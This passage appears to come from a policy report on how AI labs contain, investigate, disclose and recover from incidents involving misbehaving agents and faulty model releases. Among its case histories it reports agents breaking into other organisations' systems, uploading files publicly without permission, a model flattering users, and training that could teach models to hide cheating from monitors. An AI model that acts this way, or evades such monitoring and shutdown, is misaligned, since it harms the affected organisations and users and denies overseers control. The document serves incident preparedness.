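Stopping an agent's program doesn't cancel the passwords and keys it has obtained, so another program or another copy of the agent may still be able to use them. Under the agencies' practices, a shutdown therefore includes revoking those credentials, rebuilding compromised environments and removing anything that would let the activity resume, such as hidden communication channels. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar adds that responders should look for software packages the agent has published and notes it has left for other agents.

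The agencies specifically warn operators to guard against an agent copying model weights or running a model where nobody is monitoring it. It makes sense to block these actions first, because a copy running elsewhere would keep running whatever the lab did to the original. The lab could then cut off the agent's network access, followed by its keys to outside systems and then its access to internal tools.

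A lab can work through such a list quickly only if it knows what each agent can reach. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a NIST draft that recommends an inventory of models, agents, keys and data, with their permissions. Without this inventory, responders must search for an agent's keys while the agent may still be using them. Giving each agent only the access its task requires, as the agencies recommend, also shortens the list.

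The NIST draft also recommends defining the conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy. An agent might then, for example, have to ask a person before each action. For a released product, this would be a useful middle course between full operation and shutdown, because customers could keep working while the lab investigated.

However, a lab can't withdraw every permission a released agent has. A company that connects an agent to its email, for example, controls that connection. Under the federal practices, a lab should revoke credentials "under the organization's control", and the Mitiga co-founder says customers must revoke the rest themselves. His firm sells security services to such customers, but he describes the division of responsibility correctly. A lab's plan should therefore include instructions it can send to customers immediately.

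Customers also need to prepare for incidents. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of five countries issued guidance for organisations that use AI agents (announced in CISA, 2026). In a passage quoted by TinyFish, the agencies advise assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly and putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. For example, a company could let an agent move files to a recoverable folder but not delete them permanently.

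### Preserving evidence

Wiping a machine to stop an agent may also destroy the only record of what the agent did. The agencies ask operators to preserve the model's weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the environment in which the agent ran, and its activity logs. The logs should have timestamps, resist tampering and contain enough detail to reconstruct the agent's actions and recorded reasoning. Operators should also record actions that the controls rejected, because these can show what the agent was trying to do and how long it had been trying.

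These records matter more for AI than for ordinary software, because running the same agent again might show nothing unusual.

The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, which a lab discards after a run, but they also recommend preserving the environment after an incident. These recommendations can conflict, because an automated cleanup could delete the evidence before anyone knew an incident had occurred. A plan could prevent this by requiring the lab to keep a copy of every environment for a fixed period, or to suspend deletion as soon as a trigger fires.

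Companies can't keep every log from a released model, because the logs contain users' private conversations. The National Law Review advises them to decide before an incident how to reconcile their log-retention practices with their privacy obligations and data-deletion rules. Otherwise, engineers may delete logs they should have kept or keep personal data they had no right to keep.

The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check their findings with models outside the family involved in the incident. A related model might misread the evidence the same way as the agent that caused the incident. Investigators should also examine similar agents, which may have taken part or got past the same control.

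A lab that expects to use AI in an investigation should also test beforehand whether the model will do the work. Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor’s Test Just Broke Containment* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff could not analyse the attack with their commercial AI tools because the tools' safeguards blocked the forensic work. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

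### Whom to notify

The agencies want operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that weren't its final target, such as a supplier whose server it passed through to reach another company. Operators should also send timelines and transcripts to incident responders at the affected organisations. These records help victims find out what the agent did on their systems, which the lab may be unable to see.

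Late notice can make that search impossible. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia of one breach 84 days after it happened. An organisation that kept its logs for 90 days, which the article calls typical, would have had six days left to save them. A lab can shorten the delay by drafting notices in advance and collecting security contacts at its main customers and suppliers. It also needs someone whose job is to quickly find the right person at organisations with no prior connection to the lab.

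In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation to NIST's May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Its members would have to meet those deadlines, so they have an interest in longer ones. Still, an early report can easily be wrong about the cause. A lab can first tell victims which systems the agent reached and when, and explain the cause later.

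According to the presentation, a duty to report incidents does not replace the ability to respond to them. A lab could report an incident on time and still be unable to stop the agent involved.

After making any legally required reports, operators can voluntarily share information with NIST and the NSA. The agencies ask for these reports to cover the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, as well as the systems it broke into. They recommend telling the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. Legal advice may conflict with this. The National Law Review suggests that companies conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that they can keep the findings confidential in court. A lab that wants to share lessons should therefore decide beforehand which parts of its investigation it will publish.

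Near-misses are easy to leave unreported because nobody was harmed. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a standard record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. If labs used the same headings, a lab could check whether its own agents were vulnerable to a problem that another lab had discovered.

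A lab also needs to know whom to call if it can't contain an incident itself. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) argues for emergency protocols for when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. The lab would then probably need help from governments and from the companies whose computers the AI was using.

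### What must be true before a restart

Once the immediate danger has passed, the people running a stopped project will want to resume it. If the lab hasn't written down its conditions for a restart, they may accept the first plausible repair. The federal practices give them more to do, as The National Law Review describes:

- Rebuild the system from versions of the weights, software and settings that the operator has verified.
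- Repair the weaknesses the agent exploited, or report them to whoever can.
- Check that monitoring, logging, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms all work.
- Show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions against them.
- Record the decision to restart and the risk that remains, and prepare a report on the incident.

Replaying the incident is a demanding test of one failure, but it reveals little about others. If an agent escaped through a faulty program for downloading software, the repaired system may block the same sequence of actions but leave a similar fault in another program. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find such weaknesses frequently, so operators have good reason to look for the underlying cause as well as close the route the agent used.

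Incidents during training pose a further problem because the model may learn from them. If an agent breaks out of a test and receives a high score for the answers it finds, training on that result could make it more likely to break out again. Penalising only the escapes that monitors catch could teach it to hide them. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning resuming training in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. This recommendation doesn't solve the technical problem, but a lab that has considered the problem in advance is less likely to restart training from the wrong point.

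For a released model, the restart conditions should include the tests that exposed the fault and a gradual return to users. The lab also has to tell customers what has changed so they can decide whether to reconnect their products. A TechRadar contributor advises customers to replay the incident against their own monitoring before they turn an agent back on, rather than rely on the vendor's assurance.

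### What a drill can test

Reading a plan can reveal that it names nobody with the authority to shut down a model, but only a drill can show whether a named person responds when called. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes a general cybersecurity exercise in which a security team detects an intruder using stolen credentials, but nobody stops the intruder. The analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, and the manager responsible for the service wants more information about the effects. Meanwhile, the team sends its government partner a warning without the technical evidence needed to act on it.

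The article recommends agreeing on what counts as success before the exercise begins, since one team may be satisfied with an alert while another expects containment. Organisers should time each decision, check whether the response stopped the attack and measure its effect on the service. They should then assign someone to fix each problem and test the fix.

A discussion around a table is the cheapest kind of drill. In Brennen's 60-minute role-plays, participants make decisions about a fictional AI system. In one, a data scientist finds bias in a deepfake detector while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. CISA has also run a four-hour exercise with companies, simulating a cyberattack involving an AI system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Participants worked on how they would share information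 and cooperate.

Talking through an incident can expose confusion about who decides, but it can't show whether the shutdown mechanism works. To test the mechanism, a lab has to stop real agents in a test environment, revoke their keys and check whether the keys still work. It can then restore the system and time the whole process.

Drills tend to test the incidents their organisers have imagined. Google's engineers partly avoid this by re-creating real incidents in role-plays they call the Wheel of Misfortune, according to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*. A lab can also hold drills without warning or remove a key person halfway through, because a team that performs well when everyone is at their desks may struggle on a Sunday night.

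A drill also produces evidence that a lab can show to outsiders. FedScoop's article recommends recording which systems the team tested, when it tested them and what it left out, while protecting sensitive findings. A lab could publish that record and how long it took to stop the agents without revealing its plan to attackers.

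## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have said about their plans

OpenAI has a written plan for AI safety incidents but has published only a two-page summary of it, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic answered a question about emergency response by referring to other documents. Z.ai, a Chinese lab, claimed every capability on the survey's list but has published no safety framework that might give details.

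Labs' statements about incident response differ in how firmly they bind the lab. A promise to notify customers within 24 hours is a commitment that customers can later check. If a lab says only that it has a process for notifying customers, the statement would still be true if the notice took a month. Most of what labs have published about incident response is this kind of description, and they have published nothing about some parts of a plan.

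### Halting a release and responding to an incident

METR, in the December 2025 version of its comparison, counts how many of twelve companies' safety frameworks contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---:|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board | 12 |
| Rules for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
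| Capability thresholds that call for new protections | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Incident response is not among the nine elements METR lists. Some frameworks may still mention it, since METR looked for elements that many of them share, but it evidently isn't a standard part of a framework the way security for model weights is.

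The labs' halting conditions come closest to a rollback plan. A lab promises to stop deploying or developing a model if dangerous capabilities appear before it has suitable safeguards. For example, if a test shows that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the lab's filters can't yet block such requests, the lab holds the model back. The promise is much less useful if the filters pass their tests but fail after release, when the lab needs to know who can restrict the model, how quickly, and whom to warn.

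OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, also concentrates on prevention. A model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model with "Critical" capability must have them during development as well. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the April 2025 version, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable" for the company to track it.

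The last requirement largely explains the emphasis. A response can do little about harm that is immediate or irreparable, so a framework for such harm must focus mostly on prevention. But when a model flatters its users or an agent uploads files without permission, the lab can usually limit the harm and partly repair it. Labs have repeatedly had to deal with incidents like these, and a framework built around catastrophes is little help with them.

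Even the halting conditions may now be weaker than METR's counts suggest. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own danger thresholds. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. METR based its count for Anthropic on version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, while the Institute criticises version 3.0 for retreating from earlier commitments to pause.

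Counting labs' promises reveals little about how strong those promises are, as xAI's case shows. METR credits xAI with conditions for halting deployment. The Future of Life Institute, reviewing the company half a year later, found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's wording allows both readings. In the version METR quotes, the company outlines thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which does not commit it to using them.

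### The labs' answers on emergency response

The Future of Life Institute's survey asked companies which parts of an emergency response capability they had in place. Z.ai ticked every item listed, while OpenAI wrote its own account instead of ticking the listed items. The table compares the two labs on six parts of a plan. The OpenAI entries also draw on its other public statements up to November 2026.

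| Part | OpenAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Description: it can roll back models globally and restrict their functions | Description: it can roll back a model globally within 12 hours and has tested this in the past year |
| Triggers | Description: it has escalation thresholds, which it has not published | Description: its plan includes a threshold for starting an emergency response |
| Authority | Description: it has response leads and on-call staff. Silence on who may order a shutdown | Description: it has a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers every hour |
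| Drills | Silence | Description: it held at least one full live drill in the past year |
| Notification | Commitment to meet legal deadlines and to alert affected organisations once it is confident. Targets for telling the public | Description: it has round-the-clock contacts with government agencies. Silence on customers and the public |
| Restart | Commitment to reassess the risks of some models after a serious incident. Silence on when a stopped model may resume | Silence |

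Z.ai's answer is the most complete but also the hardest to check, because it only repeats the survey's wording, without a date for the drill, a measured rollback time or a link to a document. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" but notes that the company has no published framework.

Anthropic's answer is a single sentence with links to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the company's safety framework, its Frontier Compliance Framework of February 2026, and the transparency hub on its website. In it, Anthropic doesn't specify which of the listed capabilities it has, where in these sources to find information about them, or how quickly it could replace a faulty version of Claude.

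Anthropic's actions are better evidence than its answer. When it found the word-selection bug in September 2025, it reversed the change in a second model as a precaution, which shows that it could undo at least some changes at short notice. It has also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which is relevant to what would trigger a response. In October 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore that covers technical exchanges on incident response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The agreement is not a public statement of who would do what in an emergency.

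The published survey shows no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta, although both companies answered others. xAI did not return the survey. Google DeepMind reported that it had fully implemented version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta reported that it had implemented most of its own. These answers tell us about emergency plans only to the extent that the frameworks cover them. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind's update extends its coverage to manipulation, misalignment (behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals or limits) and internal deployment. An earlier Meta framework, quoted by METR, commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it can't mitigate the risk. That commitment is firm, but it covers development rather than models that customers already use.

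### Rolling back and restricting models

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can "rapidly roll back model deployments globally" and restrict what a model does, for example by limiting its use of tools. As evidence, it cited its 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users.

A real rollback is in some ways better evidence than a drill, because it shows the mechanism working on a service in use. But OpenAI did not say in its answer how long the rollback took, and it has elsewhere said about 24 hours, twice the survey's 12-hour limit. The rollback was also about 13 months old when the Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. A lab changes its models, chips and software a great deal in that time, so a successful rollback of one chat model in 2025 is only moderate evidence that OpenAI could roll back a different model in 2026.

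The answer also doesn't mention models used inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk processes to models deployed externally, and to internal deployments only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a test, before any customer could have asked for a rollback. OpenAI describes its incident-response plan as broad in scope, and it may well cover such tests, but the summary doesn't confirm this.

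Switching off a misbehaving agent's tools is probably more useful than rolling back its model. An agent that can't use a browser or run code can do far less damage, whichever version of the model it uses. OpenAI says it can switch off tools, but again doesn't say how long that takes or how many products it covers.

### Triggers and severity

OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. According to the framework's summary of OpenAI's response plan, the company might learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, user complaints sent through support tickets and reporting forms, regulators, or journalists. Staff might also find one while reviewing activity on or off the company's services.

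Staff then follow the plan's procedures to decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams investigate its cause, scope and impact, and contain it if necessary. These steps are sensible but so generic that almost any company could publish them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has escalation thresholds, but the summary doesn't include them.

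OpenAI is far more specific about dangerous capabilities than about what would count as an incident. In its top tier for cyberattacks, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Its framework counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm. These definitions show roughly when OpenAI would consider a model dangerous, but OpenAI does not specify how many harmful answers, or how long a monitoring failure, would lead it to declare an incident.

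How a lab defines an incident can affect what it discloses. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters investigation described in CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It promised to develop criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

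By contrast, the response to the Hugging Face attack followed a traditional security playbook, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI has a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents, so it had procedures to follow once it recognised a break-in. It had to write the reporting criteria for the wiki incident after agents had already taken over the neglected site. Under the definition the US agencies published in October, that incident would probably count as a control incident whether or not it had security consequences, because agents took significant unauthorised actions.

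### Who may stop a model

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has response leads and on-call rotations in several departments, and that research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy staff coordinate closely. This suggests that someone will be available to respond to an incident, but it doesn't show whether that person may switch off a model used by millions of people without approval.

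The bodies that OpenAI does name have a different job. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether proposed deployments are safe and makes recommendations. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The advisory group may review these decisions.

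OpenAI's documents thus describe in some detail how the company approves a release, but not how anyone would stop a model within minutes.

The power to approve or refuse may be less independent than it looks. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It raises a similar concern about Google DeepMind, where it couldn't establish which internal body can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Independence matters a good deal if the model is the company's most profitable product and the evidence against it is still incomplete, though it might not matter in an emergency if executives are reachable and willing to act.

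Z.ai says it has a named incident commander, which goes further than anything OpenAI has said on this point. The title suggests that one person directs the response, but Z.ai doesn't specify what the commander may do without permission.

### Drills

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has worked lessons from past incidents into its formal plans and keeps improving its "playbooks for rapid-response". It did not mention any emergency drills in its answer. Learning from real incidents is valuable, but it can't show how a team would handle a new kind of incident.

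In its November statement, OpenAI says it continuously tests its own containment using teams of its strongest models. The models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

Such a test is a form of prevention because it can reveal a hole before a real agent finds it. It wouldn't show whether the on-call engineer notices an escape, finds the agent's passwords and revokes them. OpenAI could learn that by running nearly the same exercise unannounced and timing the response team's actions.

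### Telling the people affected

OpenAI's clearest commitment on notification, made in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, is to determine whether it must legally report an incident and to gather the relevant information for the authorities by the required deadlines. It also considers whether to contact anyone else voluntarily.

On October 15, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company "immediately" contacts organisations its agents have harmed once it is confident that it has identified an incident. He did not commit to a timeline, according to The Straits Times, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore's government would set one.

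Much depends on what it takes to make OpenAI confident. In June, one of its agents got into files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August but didn't tell the government until September 10, at least ten days later, in an email to a public mailbox. Lehane said the company's review of past activity involved 50 petabytes of data, with AI systems flagging material for people to check. That helps explain why OpenAI didn't find the breach until August, but not why it then waited to tell the government. He acknowledged that the company should have been "a lot faster".

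Lehane also pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear from a company, while others want to know as soon as the company does. OpenAI supports formal rules, with each government setting its own deadline. Common rules would help, but OpenAI could adopt its own deadline without waiting for them. A short warning followed by a longer analysis would satisfy both kinds of government.

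### OpenAI's targets for telling the public

On September 16, 2026, less than two weeks after Reuters reported the wiki episode, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on unexpected behaviour. In one, a model under test had to cite publicly available data and couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes another, from April 2026, in which several agents had to complete a workbook using only local files. They had trouble sharing the files, so one agent uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link.

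Under OpenAI's framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour, any employee can flag a possible case. Senior safety and alignment staff decide whether it needs further investigation. Investigators then consider what happened, what they still don't know, whether anyone outside the company was affected and whether to tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports three tracks with different targets.

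| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, and may require notifying third parties or a broader safety review | None |

OpenAI aims to meet these targets but does not promise to. Their value also depends on when the countdown starts. If it starts when an employee flags a case, the public would hear of a simple case in little more than a week. If it starts only when investigators assign a track, a case could wait for months before that without missing its target.

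Either way, the targets would be a large improvement on OpenAI's record. The earliest of the six cases dates from October 2025, according to CNA, so the public learned of it about 11 months later. The workbook episode took about five months to become public.

The framework's main weakness is that it sets no deadline for large investigations. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). So the cases most likely to involve victims outside the company have no deadline. A complex investigation can reasonably take months, but OpenAI could still set a date for a first notice. It apparently wants to be able to publish early, since The Indian Express describes the framework as a way to inform the public even before OpenAI has investigated a case.

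The framework also lets OpenAI decide what to disclose. The company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. For now, when there is no report, outsiders can't tell whether nothing happened or OpenAI judged that an event didn't qualify. OpenAI cautions that the six reports don't cover every known case or show how often misalignment occurs. CNA notes that the company has acknowledged some incidents only after others made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository.

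OpenAI has defended its earlier silence by arguing that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objects that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days from learning of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it. This objection is strong when an agent breaks into someone's systems, but weaker when its behaviour causes no breach, such as hiding a mistake from a user. The Next Web accepts that the distinction OpenAI drew between the two is real.

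Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, say OpenAI was rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The response plan OpenAI summarised in May already allowed employees to raise incidents, so the company seems to have had a general reporting route and added one specifically for misalignment after the events of the summer.

### Pausing and restarting a training run

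OpenAI's most detailed statement on stopping an agent covers only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for making a safety case for this stage. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on such arguments, and OpenAI concedes it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

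The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main recommendations. A live monitor should watch the agents and aim to catch nearly every harmful action, even if it also raises false alarms. A serious alert should page a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before the agent can do harm. The lab should store transcripts where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage, so that an agent that has learned to hide its actions can't delete the record and investigators can't change it by accident.

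Other recommendations are meant to keep training from making the problem worse. Graders should penalise models that exploit flaws in a test instead of doing the task, but automated graders shouldn't have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalised a model for writing "I will cheat", the model might learn to cheat without writing it, and the monitor would lose its best evidence of cheating.

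OpenAI has already found this rule hard to follow. It told the Future of Life Institute that graders had accidentally scored some of this reasoning in models it later released. OpenAI fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful to monitors.

These guidelines match much of what the US agencies recommended two and a half weeks later, including automatic pauses and tamper-resistant records. But they are not commitments, and they don't cover models in use inside the company or by the public. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts the measures would be enough but thinks labs would be far ahead of where they are now if they fully implemented them.

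By November, OpenAI was describing some of these plans as current practice. It wrote that it had rebuilt its research systems to cut whole clusters of machines off from the internet, and that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It had also paused training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI presents the changes as lessons from the attack on another company, Hugging Face, which taught it not to rely only on isolating agents, even though its May framework had already listed isolation, restricted network access and monitoring among its security measures.

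None of these statements sets conditions for restarting a run after an incident. The closest are the required safety reviews, which must take place before a model moves to the next stage. But this requirement doesn't apply to a run that resumes within the same stage, so it wouldn't by itself stop a team from fixing one flaw and continuing.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, when the company approves a model, it records why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that judgement might no longer hold. If something such as a serious incident undermines the judgement for a released model covered by EU law, OpenAI commits to reassessing the risks and updating its report on the model. In the framework, the conditions lead only to this reassessment and update, but OpenAI could also use them as triggers for restricting or withdrawing the model, and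 as tests the model has to pass before it returns.

### Whether labs should publish their plans

OpenAI doesn't explain in its framework why it publishes a summary instead of the plan, but security is an obvious reason. If attackers knew that a lab investigates any account with more than 100 suspicious requests an hour, they could send 90. With a list of the people on call, they would know whom to deceive or distract before an attack.

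Legal exposure may also encourage labs to keep their commitments vague. California's law on frontier AI, in a passage METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The requirement is meant to make labs keep their promises, but a lab that puts a 12-hour limit on rollbacks in its framework could break the law by taking 13 hours. It would run almost no risk if it wrote that it responds "as appropriate".

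Labs may also have to withhold details to protect the victims of an incident. Lehane told reporters that OpenAI lets the organisations affected by its past incidents choose whether it names them, and otherwise publishes a general account. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it is keeping back a related document, its plan for keeping highly capable AI controllable, because the field is developing rapidly and many uncertainties remain. This is the least convincing of the reasons, because a company can publish a plan and mark the parts it expects to change, as OpenAI does by labelling most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory.

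The main argument against keeping these plans confidential is that outsiders can't check a plan they haven't seen. A plan might name an executive who left a year ago, or assume that a rollback takes an hour when nobody has tested one. When OpenAI released its disclosure framework, its head of alignment research, Kai Chen, argued more broadly that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the labs can examine. Chen made the remarks to Wired, and The Indian Express quoted them. The Future of Life Institute gives a reason not to take labs at their word, having found that reassuring public statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverge from how their companies behave.

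The reasons for secrecy apply much more to some parts of a plan than to others. Detection thresholds and staff names can help an attacker. It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that the head of security can order a shutdown without anyone else's approval, that the last drill took place in March, or that the lab needed nine hours to restore an older model. Reporting past results would also carry less legal risk than promising to repeat them.

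An independent auditor could examine the rest in confidence. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's safety framework already commits the company to third-party audits. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, and that body could decide what such an audit should cover. To check more than a plan's wording, the auditor would have to choose when to hold a drill and time the response.

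## Rollbacks and withdrawals of released models since 2025

Labs publish few details of their plans, so the best evidence of how quickly they can correct or remove a released model comes from past cases. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. That summer, xAI temporarily switched off its chatbot Grok, and Anthropic reversed faulty changes to the software that runs Claude. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, a model it considered sound, to comply with a government order.

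### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users on April 24 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it. Users soon found that the model praised almost any idea they put to it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

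The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score that guides reinforcement learning, which could reward flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting flattery.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated behaviour tests and in a small user trial. The company's safety tests mostly measured the harm a malicious user could do with the model, so a model that endangered a well-meaning user by agreeing with them could pass. No pre-release test specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

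OpenAI overruled the expert testers who had doubts about the update, because the trial results were good and the testers' doubts rested only on an impression. It later called this "the wrong call". At the time, its review process did not formally treat a model's personality as a reason to block a release, so the testers' doubts were unlikely to stop the update.

OpenAI monitored use of the update over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night and began the 24-hour rollback on Monday. Everyone therefore had the unmodified update for about two days. Some paying users kept it, with the new prompt, until at least Tuesday, according to a post by Altman quoted in Neowin.

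OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on Tuesday, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In it, the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback but did not mention the testers' doubts, which it disclosed in a longer account on May 2. Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" and later compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage.

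OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. Problems such as flattery or deception can now block a release even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement, and the company promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would announce even small updates, with their known limitations. These measures make another bad release less likely, but OpenAI did not promise a faster rollback in either post or mention contacting people who had received dangerous advice.

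### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. It traced the problem to three faults in the software that serves Claude, not to the model's weights.

The first fault began on August 5 and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to read much longer texts. It initially misrouted 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic between servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Once a request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users had good reason to complain repeatedly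 while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

On August 25 Anthropic introduced a configuration error on its Google chips. The error occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer or make obvious syntax errors in code. The word-selection bug appeared at almost the same time and was much harder to pin down, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

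Anthropic normally tries changes on a small group first, but its evaluations were too noisy to reveal these faults. It also had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's change to traffic, because such changes were routine. A lab could make this connection faster by plotting complaints against a dated list of all its changes, including those nobody expects to affect quality.

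Anthropic fixed two of the three faults with rollbacks, which restored earlier software without changing the models' weights. It reversed the configuration error on September 2, eight days after introducing it. It reversed the word-selection change after 10 days for Haiku 3.5 and after 18 days for Opus 3. The routing fault needed a repair, which Anthropic began to deploy on September 4, 30 days after the fault appeared.

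Before it had finished deploying a fix for the routing fault, Anthropic told users that the incident was resolved. Its September 9 notice, part of *Model output quality* (2025), said the fault had ended on September 4. According to Anthropic's later postmortem, the fix did not reach all of its own platform until September 16. Very few requests may have been misrouted in between, but customers who read the notice had no reason to keep checking. The postmortem, published on September 17, gives September 18 as the completion date for the fix on Amazon's cloud.

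Anthropic's subsequent changes focused on detection, which had caused most of the delay. It added a check for stray characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. Claude Code's quality still declined the following spring, for different reasons, and the decline again took weeks to correct.

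### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who tag it on X, the social network he also owns. In May 2025 it began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

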